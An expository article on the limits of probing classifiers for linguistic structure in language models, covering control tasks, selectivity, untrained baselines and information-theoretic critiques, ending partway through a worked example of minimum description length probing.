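# Limits of probing for linguistic structure in language models

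## What is a probe, and what does its accuracy measure?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a language model's internal vectors contain. A researcher collects the vectors that a trained model computes for the words of some text, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of each word from its vector alone. The property is often grammatical, such as whether the word is a noun or is in the past tense. When the probe predicts well on text it was not trained on, researchers have often concluded that the model encodes the property, or even that it knows some grammar. Probing takes little compute and works on nearly any model whose vectors can be inspected, but it is harder to establish which conclusions its scores justify.

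### Representations, layers and word tokens

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, most often by predicting each word from the words before it. Networks compute with numbers, so each word must enter as a vector, a list of often several hundred or several thousand numbers. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains that older word-embedding models such as Word2Vec (2013) assigned one fixed vector to each word type. A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and each occurrence of it in a text is a token. The phrases "to drink" and "the drink" contain two tokens of the type *drink*, and Word2Vec gives both the same vector, though one is a verb and the other a noun.

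Modern models pass that first vector through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below and computes new ones, mixing in information from other words in the text. The two tokens of *drink* can therefore have quite different vectors in higher layers. The vector that a model computes for a word or sentence at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. In Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2024, each representation of a word token consists of 4,096 numbers. The numbers are unlabeled, and nobody can tell a noun from a verb by looking at them, so researchers train a classifier to do it.

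### Part-of-speech tagging

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, in *Holmes*, surveyed 274 probing studies published from 2015 to 2023 and found that part-of-speech tagging was the most probed task of all. The task is to give every word token a tag for its grammatical category, and a program that does this is a tagger. Part of a sample sentence from Marcus (1993), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, looks like this:

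| Word | Tag | Meaning of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| managers | NNS | plural noun |
| here | RB | adverb |
| always | RB | adverb |
| buck | VBP | present-tense verb, not third person singular |
| up | RP | particle |
| nervous | JJ | adjective |
| newcomers | NNS | plural noun |

Some of these tags depend on context. *Buck* can also be a noun, and *up* is a preposition in "run up a hill" but a particle in "run up a bill". The tagger that first processed this sentence labelled *up* as a preposition and *buck* as an infinitive or imperative, and human annotators corrected both.

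The sentence comes from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words of American English. A program first tagged the corpus, and people then corrected the tags. There are 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols, and over half of the corpus is also annotated with syntactic structure. Universal Dependencies is an open project in which more than 600 contributors annotate treebanks (corpora with tags and syntactic trees) in many languages, using one scheme with 17 part-of-speech tags. The project's *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release.

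### The experiment, step by step

The researcher first freezes the model's weights so that later training can't alter the vectors it produces. The model then processes the sentences of a treebank, and the researcher stores the vector h from a chosen layer for each word token. Language models split many words into pieces, each with its own vector, so the researcher must also choose which piece will represent the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the last piece, while *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) uses the first. Accuracies from experiments that look the same may therefore not be comparable.

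Next the researcher pairs each vector with its treebank tag and divides the pairs into portions. When a dataset has no predefined split, Waldis and colleagues use 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for development and 20 per cent for testing. During training, an optimiser adjusts the probe's weights so that the probe assigns high probability to the treebank's tag. The researcher uses the development portion to choose settings, then runs the probe on the test portion, which has not been used until this point. Accuracy is the fraction of test pairs for which the probe's most probable tag matches the treebank's.

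Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's performance as Perf(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the model, D_O is the data used to train the model, and D_P is the data used to train and test the probe. A score such as 97 per cent therefore depends on the probe and both datasets as well as the model.

### Linear and multilayer probes

The simplest probe in common use is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define theirs as

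softmax(Ah + b)

Here A is a table of weights with one row per tag, and b holds one constant per tag. To score "plural noun", the probe multiplies the numbers in that tag's row by the corresponding numbers in h, adds up the products and adds the tag's constant. Softmax then turns the scores s into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of tag k is exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all tags j. For Llama-3-8B and the 17 universal tags, A would hold 17 × 4,096 = 69,632 weights.

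Such a probe draws a flat boundary between any two tags. It scores tag i above tag j exactly when (a_i − a_j)·h + (b_i − b_j) > 0, where a_i and a_j are the rows of A for those tags. A linear probe can therefore do well only if flat boundaries already separate the tags in the model's vectors.

A multilayer perceptron probe, or MLP probe, adds at least one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, it computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and g replaces every negative number with zero, which lets the boundary bend. A small MLP probe could therefore pick out a tag that applies exactly when one of two numbers in h is high and the other is low, which no linear probe could do. When a linear probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that flat boundaries cannot separate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,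 therefore warn against concluding from a low score that a model does not encode a property.

An MLP's extra flexibility also lets it learn more of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's default MLP has 1,000 hidden units and would have over four million weights if applied to Llama-3-8B's vectors. Researchers who favour linear probes say they want to find information that is easily accessible, while those who favour MLPs reply that a useful property need not be encoded linearly. The choice barely affects accuracy for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted the Penn Treebank's tags from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 97.2 per cent accuracy, and their MLP with one hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent.

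### What to compare a score with

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which cannot be answered without a comparison. The lowest sensible comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of a rule that ignores the vector and always outputs the most common label. If nouns are the most common label and make up one word in five, this rule scores 20 per cent. It can score much higher on a yes-or-no property. If one word in ten is a determiner, answering "not a determiner" every time scores 90 per cent.

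Ignoring a rare label lowers macro F1, which Waldis and colleagues use for classification tasks, much more than it lowers accuracy. For each label, F1 combines the fraction of the probe's uses of the label that are right with the fraction of the true cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, giving every label equal weight. The rule that never outputs "determiner" scores zero for that label, so its macro F1 is about 0.47 even though its accuracy is 90 per cent.

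Even so, a probe can easily beat the majority baseline if its input vector identifies the word, because many word types nearly always take the same tag. Bondielli and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3-8B using GUM, an English treebank in the Universal Dependencies collection. A probe on layer 30 reached an accuracy of 0.92, and a probe on the embedding layer, where the vectors do not yet depend on context, reached 0.88. The layer 30 result is far above the majority baseline but only four points above the embedding layer. Both comparisons are valid, but they give very different impressions, so a claim that a property is decodable is informative only if it names the kind of probe used and the baseline that the probe beats.

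### From 2015 to the present

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight examined what syntax a neural translation system had learned without having any built in, and Alain and Bengio proposed the same technique for image models. Ettinger, Adi, Conneau, Hupkes and their colleagues gave probing a more settled form between 2016 and 2018. These researchers were mostly reacting to how opaque the new networks were. They could learn little about a network's internals from its translation score, but they could use a probe to test for one simple property at a time.

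By 2023 classifiers were the standard tool, and 74 per cent of the studies in Waldis and colleagues' survey used them. Researchers had tried 72 per cent of the tasks on BERT, a Google model from 2018, and hardly any on larger models such as Llama 2. Holmes, the benchmark that Waldis and colleagues built in response, applies linear probes to the last layer of 59 models across 208 datasets. Some of these models are encoders, which compute each word's vector from the words on both sides. Decoders, which include most of today's large models, use only the preceding words, so a decoder's vector for *buck* in the example sentence cannot reflect the *up* that follows it. In the Holmes results for models of up to 220 million parameters, encoders had a mean winning rate of 52 per cent against other models, compared with 21 per cent for decoders. The gap was widest for word structure and syntax.

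Li and Subramani applied the method to newer and larger models. They trained linear and MLP probes at every layer of 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages, using labels from Universal Dependencies. Some probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and others predicted its lexeme, or dictionary word (*walk* for *walked*). In English, linear probes predicted inflection with roughly 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy across the layers. Their accuracy on lexemes started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, and in Turkish it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. The method was still in ordinary use in October 2026, when *Every Part Has Its Role* reported linear probes for nouns, verbs and adjectives at nine layers of models that had been trained further.

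### Four claims behind one number

Take Hewitt and Liang's 97.2 per cent on ELMo. It is tempting to read a figure like that as support for four claims at once:

1. This probe can predict the treebank's tags from ELMo's vectors.
2. The vectors, and not the probe, supply the answer.
3. The treebank's tags are correct.
4. ELMo uses part of speech when it predicts words.

The score directly supports only the first. Accuracy is the share of positions at which the probe's tags match the treebank's. Neither set of tags includes ELMo's own predictions, an independent check on the tags, or a record of how the probe produced its output.

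Researchers have not always distinguished these claims. Belinkov collects passages from early papers that treat a good score as evidence of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms. Some papers went further and interpreted a linear probe as revealing the features that the network uses. Waldis and colleagues treat probe scores as an approximation of a model's "linguistic competence", which is also a much broader claim than accuracy supports, since accuracy measures only the agreement between two lists of tags.

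A probe with enough weights and examples can memorise which tag goes with which word, provided that the vector identifies the word. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, which assign random labels to word types, to measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. Accuracy measures agreement with the treebank's labels, so when a label is wrong, a probe that outputs the correct tag is marked wrong.

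The claim that a model uses the information is the furthest from what the experiment measures. A model uses a piece of information if changing that information changes what the model does. But Belinkov points out that once the researcher has stored the vectors, the experiment no longer involves the model's original task. Barez and colleagues add that a representation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Every Part Has Its Role* hints at a gap between what can be decoded and what helps the model. Its models with training data augmented for all the parts of speech changed most in how decodable those categories were, but they did not perform best on other tasks. Augmentation for verbs alone brought the most consistent gains, without a correspondingly large rise in decodability. This evidence is suggestive at most, since task performance depends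 on much besides part of speech.

Li and Subramani intervened on the vectors by adding the average difference between *-ing* forms and *-ed* forms to the representation of a word like *jumped*. In most models, adding even a moderate amount of this difference shifted the probe's predicted inflection towards *-ing*. They did not measure whether the model's own text changed, and they state that their classifiers detect correlations, not causal mechanisms.

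## Did the representation supply the answer, or did the probe learn the task?

A probe that tags parts of speech well may have found nouns and verbs already separated in the model's vectors, or it may have memorised the tag of each word. More generally, Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves everything about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

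### The control task

To build a control task for tagging, Hewitt and Liang assign a random tag to each word type in the treebank. Every token of that type then gets the same tag, whatever the sentence. They draw from the 45 tags in their data, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the text. The vectors and the kind of probe stay the same.

Suppose a treebank consists of two sentences, "dogs fish" and "fish swim". It has three word types, and the random draw labels *dogs* a preposition, *fish* an adjective and *swim* an adverb.

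| Sentence | Token | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs fish | dogs | noun | preposition |
| dogs fish | fish | verb | adjective |
| fish swim | fish | noun | adjective |
| fish swim | swim | verb | adverb |

A probe that can only recognise words gets all four control tags right, but it must give *fish* the same real tag both times, so it gets only three of the four real tags right. A probe that can only tell nouns from verbs gets all four real tags right. On the control task, it must give both nouns the same label and both verbs the same label, so it gets at most one noun and one verb right, or two tags out of four.

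Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The word recogniser has a selectivity of 75 − 100 = −25, and the noun-verb probe has 100 − 50 = 50. In a real treebank, each real tag covers thousands of word types with different random labels, so the noun-verb probe would do far worse on the control task than it does here.

Memorising only helps with words in the probe's training sentences, so control accuracy can be no higher than the share of test tokens whose types occur in those sentences, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

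### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank, using vectors from ELMo's first layer. Their second task was dependency-edge prediction. In a dependency tree, each word except the root attaches to another word, its head. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns attach to *chase*. The probe takes the vectors of the whole sentence as input and predicts each word's head. The control version randomly assigns each word type one of three behaviours: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

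Because this task concerns pairs of words, the simplest probe is bilinear. It scores word j as the head of word i by computing h_jᵀAh_i, where A is a table of learned weights. These are the results with default settings:

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
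| Tagging | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the tagging probe raises accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points, which is too little to mean much when some of the treebank's tags are wrong. It raises accuracy on the control task by 21.6 points. On dependency edges, the MLP with one hidden layer learns the random attachments slightly better than the grammatical ones.

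The MLP's control score of 92.8 shows that it could have memorised a great deal, but not that it did so when it learned the real tags. A probe that found ready-made parts of speech in ELMo would have the same control score if it also had the capacity to memorise. Low selectivity therefore makes a high score hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the representation lacks the property. The linear probe may also have memorised some of the real tags, since it too learned random tags for most of the text.

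### Limiting what a probe can memorise

Researchers had mostly restrained their probes with dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside a probe to zero at each training step. Hewitt and Liang found that it did not help MLP probes on tagging. With 40 per cent dropout, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for two. A likely reason is that dropout is meant to stop a classifier from learning quirks of the training data that don't recur in the test data. In a control task *fish* has the same random tag in both, so memorising it pays off in both. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, raising its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. (The paper's running text gives 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but its table of results shows that the figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

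Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better for tagging. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the MLP with one hidden layer still scored 97.2 on the real tags, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6. The ten numbers that the probe can now take from a word's vector are evidently enough to tell the tags apart, but they leave it less capacity to memorize an arbitrary label for each word type. Restricting the linear probe to ten intermediate numbers lowered its control accuracy to 64.0 and raised its selectivity to 33.0, while its accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.2 points. The usual MLP probes, with hundreds of hidden units, were far larger than the task needed.

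Selectivity was harder to improve for probes that predict dependency edges. Training on fewer sentences made tagging probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions, but on edges it reduced accuracy too much. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked for some probes at some settings. After tuning, an MLP with two hidden layers still scored higher than the bilinear probe, 92.8 to 91.0. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that ELMo's vectors contain some information about syntactic trees that a bilinear probe can't extract. They may be right, but the MLP also scored higher on the control task, 89.8 to 83.1, so its advantage might instead come from its greater capacity to memorise.

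Hewitt and Liang also compared the tagging probes' mistakes. The default MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", where the treebank tags *rental* as an adjective. The linear probe was better at singular proper nouns. The MLP often labelled *Dataproducts*, and *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, apparently because of the final *-s*. They suggest that the MLP detected separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them itself. If so, a flexible probe can output a category it has built from simpler features, even if the model doesn't represent that category.

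### Comparing layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2 against 96.6. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0, and the MLP probe showed the same reversal. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the original word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify each word and use that as a cue.

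The second layer is more selective only because its control accuracy is six points lower. Subtracting selectivity from tagging accuracy gives a control accuracy of 71.2 on the first layer and 65.2 on the second. Tagging accuracy also falls, from 97.2 to 96.6, so the higher selectivity doesn't show that the second layer contains more grammar. Any layer from which word identity is harder to read will tend to look more selective, even if its information about parts of speech is no better. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that word identity is a less plausible explanation of tagging accuracy on the second layer than on the first. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective for all their probes, but their bilinear probe for dependency edges had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

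### Untrained models

Besides changing the labels, as a control task does, the other common check is to change the model. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained MLP probes on vectors from an untrained LSTM with random weights. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence one word at a time. With all the labelled data, these probes came within 3 points of probes on the best trained language model at part-of-speech tagging, and within 8 points at supertagging, a harder task in which 1,327 tags describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

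Probes can do well on an untrained network because its random weights scramble the input without erasing it. The same word in the same surroundings always produces the same vector, so with enough examples a probe can learn which vectors go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation in two ways. First, when they cut the probes' training data to 1 per cent, the untrained network's scores dropped below those of a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag, while the best trained model lost only 2 points on part of speech. Second, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 words, and the untrained network beat every trained one. Training seems to make grammatical categories easier to recover from the vectors but exact words harder to recover.

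Unlike a control task, an untrained baseline can rule out the possibility that the network's architecture and input are enough to produce the score without any learning. Hewitt and Liang's results show why selectivity can't rule this out. They fed ELMo's context-independent word vectors through untrained layers that mixed in context, and a linear probe on the output still had a selectivity of 20.6, well above zero.

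The linear probe's accuracy was 96.3 on this untrained network and 96.6 on ELMo's second layer, and an MLP probe's was 97.1 and 97.0. But the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, more than ten points higher than on the untrained network, which suggests that probes reach similar accuracy on the two networks by different means. Accuracy alone would make it seem that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

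*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the untrained baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found "responses" to human emotions in a dead fish. The researchers trained linear probes for part of speech on each layer of BERT and on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, using 500 sentences. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is (1 + k)/101. Only the middle layers of the trained BERT scored significantly above the random copies, though every layer may look good beside a majority baseline. In the same test on the sentiment of film reviews, no layer scored significantly above the random copies.

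The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about part of speech. Much of that information is already in the vectors that enter the network, and it survives passing through random layers. The test measures what training has added, and its result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. For a probe that predicts where places are on the map, the same paper reports a test on a small model, Pythia-160M, in which only the layers above the trained word vectors were randomised. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38 per cent. Comparing the trained model with this baseline isolates what the upper layers learned, whereas a fully random network also removes what the word vectors learned.

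### Negative selectivity

Selectivity is the difference between scores on two tasks, one of which may be harder than the other. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, encountered this problem when they tracked 12 properties through the training of the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They used linear probes, and their control tasks for syntax followed Hewitt and Liang's design. Selectivity was negative at all 19 points in training that they examined for two properties, the distance between a word and its head and the word's depth in the syntactic tree.

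Both properties depend far more on the sentence than on the word. *Dogs* may be next to its head in one sentence and six words away in another. A linear probe can easily read word identity from these models, so the random labels are easier to learn than the real ones. Negative selectivity here does not mean that the models lack information about dependency length, or even that the probe relied on memory. Selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training, so the probes were extracting more information about them, though they never scored higher on the real tasks than on the control task.

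The toy word recogniser also had negative selectivity, but for a different reason: it could only memorise. Selectivity alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so zero is not a pass mark. Comparing selectivity between two properties can also mislead, because one may follow word identity more closely than the other.

The same paper contains the opposite distortion. Wang and colleagues also trained probes to predict statistics of word sequences, such as how probable a word is given the word before it. Here a "type" is a pair of words, and no type occurred in both the training and the test data. A control probe therefore could not predict the random value assigned to a new pair. It did worse than a rule that always predicts the average, so its score was negative on the scale they used. Subtracting this negative score made the selectivity of the probes higher than their actual scores.

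### Matching the control to the shortcut

Word memorisation is only one way for a probe to succeed without reading the property of interest. A control task can rule out a shortcut only if that shortcut works on the control task's test data. If it doesn't, the control probe will fail whatever its capacity, and the researcher will learn nothing from the failure. The researcher therefore has to decide which shortcut to test for before building the control.

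A probe can succeed at a control task by memorising only if each word keeps its random label, and descriptions of the method sometimes omit this requirement. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, probed BERT and Llama models for meaning, with randomly sampled labels as their control. Their probe for whether the subject of a sentence is animate scored 1.000 on BERT's vector for the subject and 0.494 on the control, and they concluded that their probes were highly selective. But if the labels were drawn afresh for each example, any probe, however large, would score this close to chance, because nothing it memorised in training would apply to the test.

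In a second, more informative check, Feng and colleagues gave BERT the subject without the rest of the sentence, and the probe still scored 1.000. Since the word alone was enough, memorisation is a risk. For telicity, which is whether a verb describes an action with an endpoint, accuracy was 0.829 with the sentence and 0.748 without it. The difference is a direct estimate of how much the context contributed.

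*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each test question a fixed random answer letter, which looks closer to the original design. But the study uses cross-validation, which tests a probe on portions of the data left out of its training. If each question falls into only one portion, the probe is never trained on the random letters of the questions used to test it, so memorisation can't improve its score.

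Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, chose not to use a control task. They asked language models to count letters in words, which the models did badly, and trained linear probes to predict the correct count from the models' vectors. For most layers, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time. They argue that control tasks don't fit this setting because no word in the test data occurs in the training data, so a probe that had memorised words could only guess. They add that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

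Their main argument is sound. A word-type control would fail here by construction, as it did for Wang and colleagues' word pairs. Their point about linear probes is weaker, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 71.2 on random tags. Keeping the words separate also does not remove every shortcut. The probes for whole words use the vector of the word's last piece, and different words can end in the same piece. A probe could learn to predict at least two *s*'s for words ending in *-ness*. It could also use the word's length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. Attaching random labels to final pieces would be a suitable control for the first shortcut, and a classifier given only the word's length would serve as a baseline for the second.

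Sometimes a probe may be able to predict labels from position alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained small networks on artificial tasks such as tracking nested brackets, then gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. This breaks the link between a sequence and its labels but keeps whatever can be predicted from position. On the bracket task, control probes trained on the reassigned labels scored about 24 per cent, which is what position alone would give, while the real probes scored 100 per cent.

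In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step, then copied a vector from one point in the reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. This sometimes made the answer correct, and a linear probe had to predict from the vector whether it would. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising where in the chain a vector came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls for position.

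In their first control, they gave all the vectors at a given position the same random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position, so that each position kept its true success rate and nothing else was predictable. They measured how often a probe ranked a successful vector above an unsuccessful one, with 0.5 as chance. Averaged over 25 tasks on Llama, the real probes scored 0.836, the first control 0.615 and the second 0.552. The first control measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary facts about positions, while the second measures how well it can do the actual task from position alone, which is closer to Mehrafarin and Konstas's concern.

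Grammar has an equivalent of that second control. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They used sentences in which a noun of the opposite number comes between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The majority baseline, which always guesses the more common answer, scored 66.9 per cent. A rule based only on the last token before the verb scored 84.7 per cent, probably because that token is often the intervening noun, whose number is the opposite of the verb's. The probe scored 93 per cent, 26 points above the majority baseline but only about 8 above the last-token rule.

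## If a representation already contains everything, what does a probe measure?

Control tasks and untrained baselines depend on a difference between a representation that supplies the answer and a probe that learns the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that there is no such difference. People often describe probing as measuring how much information a representation holds about a property, and Pimentel and colleagues take "information" in its mathematical sense. In that sense, a model's vectors hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself, whether or not the model has learned any grammar.

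### Mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If T is the tag of a word picked at random from a text, and p(t) is the share of words with tag t, then

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. Some tags are much more common than others, so the 16 tags in Pimentel and colleagues' English treebank have an entropy of only 3.61 bits. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. Mutual information is the difference:

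I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A label that never varies shows why the subtraction matters. A probe will predict it perfectly, but the mutual information is zero because there is no uncertainty to remove. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses such a label to show how raw probe scores can mislead.

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind H(T | R), so researchers estimate it with a probe. For each test word, they take −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the treebank's tag. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. The average cost is the probe's cross-entropy, and

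cross-entropy = H(T | R) + probe error

The probe error, which is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, is never negative, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. In English, H(T) is about 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least about 3.38 bits about the tag. A high cross-entropy can come from varied labels, low mutual information or a poor probe. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits this decomposition to Zhu and Rudzicz.

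### The argument, premise by premise

1. Probing is an attempt to estimate I(T; R).
2. The model computes R from the sentence S alone. By the data-processing inequality, computation can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. No two word tokens in different contexts ever get the same vector. In principle, one could therefore work back from R to S, and the same inequality gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
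4. So I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The second premise is hard to dispute, because anything that can be predicted from the vector can also be predicted from the sentence by computing the vector first. To support the third premise, Pimentel and colleagues argue that two vectors of real numbers have practically no chance of being exactly equal. They set aside the rounding that computers do.

Newer work supports the third premise for decoders. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard conditions, a decoder with random initial weights gives different texts different final vectors with probability one, and that training preserves this property. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. From the vectors at one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered all 100 test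 texts exactly.

The proof doesn't cover BERT, which is an encoder. For decoders, S also has to mean the text up to the word, because a decoder's vector doesn't depend on later text (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026).

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, the information is still there. But their proof also applies before training, so an untrained decoder's representations have the same mutual information with the tags as a trained one's. Mutual information therefore can't show what the model has learned. Anyone who wants probing to show this has to reject the first premise.

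### The strongest probe

If the goal is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on new text, however large it is, because it gives the tightest bound. This contradicts the advice to keep probes small and to choose between them by selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning a language includes learning its words.

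They also reply to Hewitt and Liang's example of the flexible probe that labelled *Dataproducts* a plural proper noun. They argue that more accurate probes make fewer mistakes overall and so are less likely to mislead. In that experiment, however, the flexible probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, which is little reason to trust it more.

For their own experiment, they trained 50 MLP probes of varying size for each estimate and kept the best on validation data. They used the multilingual version of BERT and treebanks in 11 languages. For comparison they used fastText, which gives each word type one vector built partly from its spelling, and "one-hot" vectors, which only identify the word. These are five of the languages, with cross-entropies in bits:

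| Language | Tag entropy | BERT | fastText | One-hot | BERT's gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

BERT beat fastText on part-of-speech tags in only five of the 11 languages, and by at most 8.8 per cent of the tag entropy. It won in all 11 on dependency labels, such as subject and object, but its largest gain was 12.2 per cent, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor test of contextual vectors, because most words are not very ambiguous.

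Negative gains are impossible under their own theory, because BERT's vector identifies the word and so must hold at least as much information as fastText's. The Turkish fastText probe shows that at most about 0.23 bits of uncertainty can remain, so at least 0.13 of the 0.36 bits for BERT must be probe error. The gap between fastText and one-hot vectors is even larger. Both identify the word, so in theory their cross-entropies should be nearly equal, but in Turkish they are 0.23 and 0.88. This is probably because a one-hot vector tells a probe nothing about a word that wasn't in its training data, whereas a fastText vector reflects the word's spelling.

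These estimates therefore depend heavily on how well a probe can learn from a limited treebank. *Bird's Eye* (2021) notes that mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. Pimentel and colleagues accept this difficulty and conclude that a perfect probe would measure how much a sentence helps someone guess a word's tag, beyond what the word itself provides, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT. They recommend that researchers define and measure ease of extraction instead.

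### The reply: information can be hard to read

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares a plain document with an encrypted copy. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information includes anything that could be recovered with unlimited computation, even by breaking the encryption, but the plain version is far more useful. Similarly, a model can make parts of speech easier to extract without adding any information about them. Pimentel and colleagues had inferred from the data-processing inequality that probing makes little sense. Hewitt and colleagues accept the inequality but conclude that mutual information is the wrong quantity for probes to measure.

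A probe seems better understood as measuring how easy a property is to extract, since trained and untrained models differ in ways that probes can detect. But "easy" can mean that a probe needs few examples to learn the property, that a simple probe is enough, or that a probe of one chosen kind can extract it.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits a sender who has the vectors and their tags would need to transmit the tags to a receiver who has only the vectors. Without a probe, sending n tags takes n log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible tags. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

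Their online code avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits the first block of tags without one, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If tᵢ is the number of tags sent after block i, θᵢ is the probe trained on them, and there are S blocks, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(tags tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors), with i from 1 to S − 1

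Suppose there are eight words and four possible tags, and the sender uses blocks of two, two and four. Vectors A and B come from different models.

| Block | Probability of each correct tag, A | Bits, A | Probability of each correct tag, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1–2 | 0.25 (no probe yet) | 4 | 0.25 (no probe yet) | 4 |
| Words 3–4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Words 5–8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4 |
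| Total | | 7.3 | | 12 |

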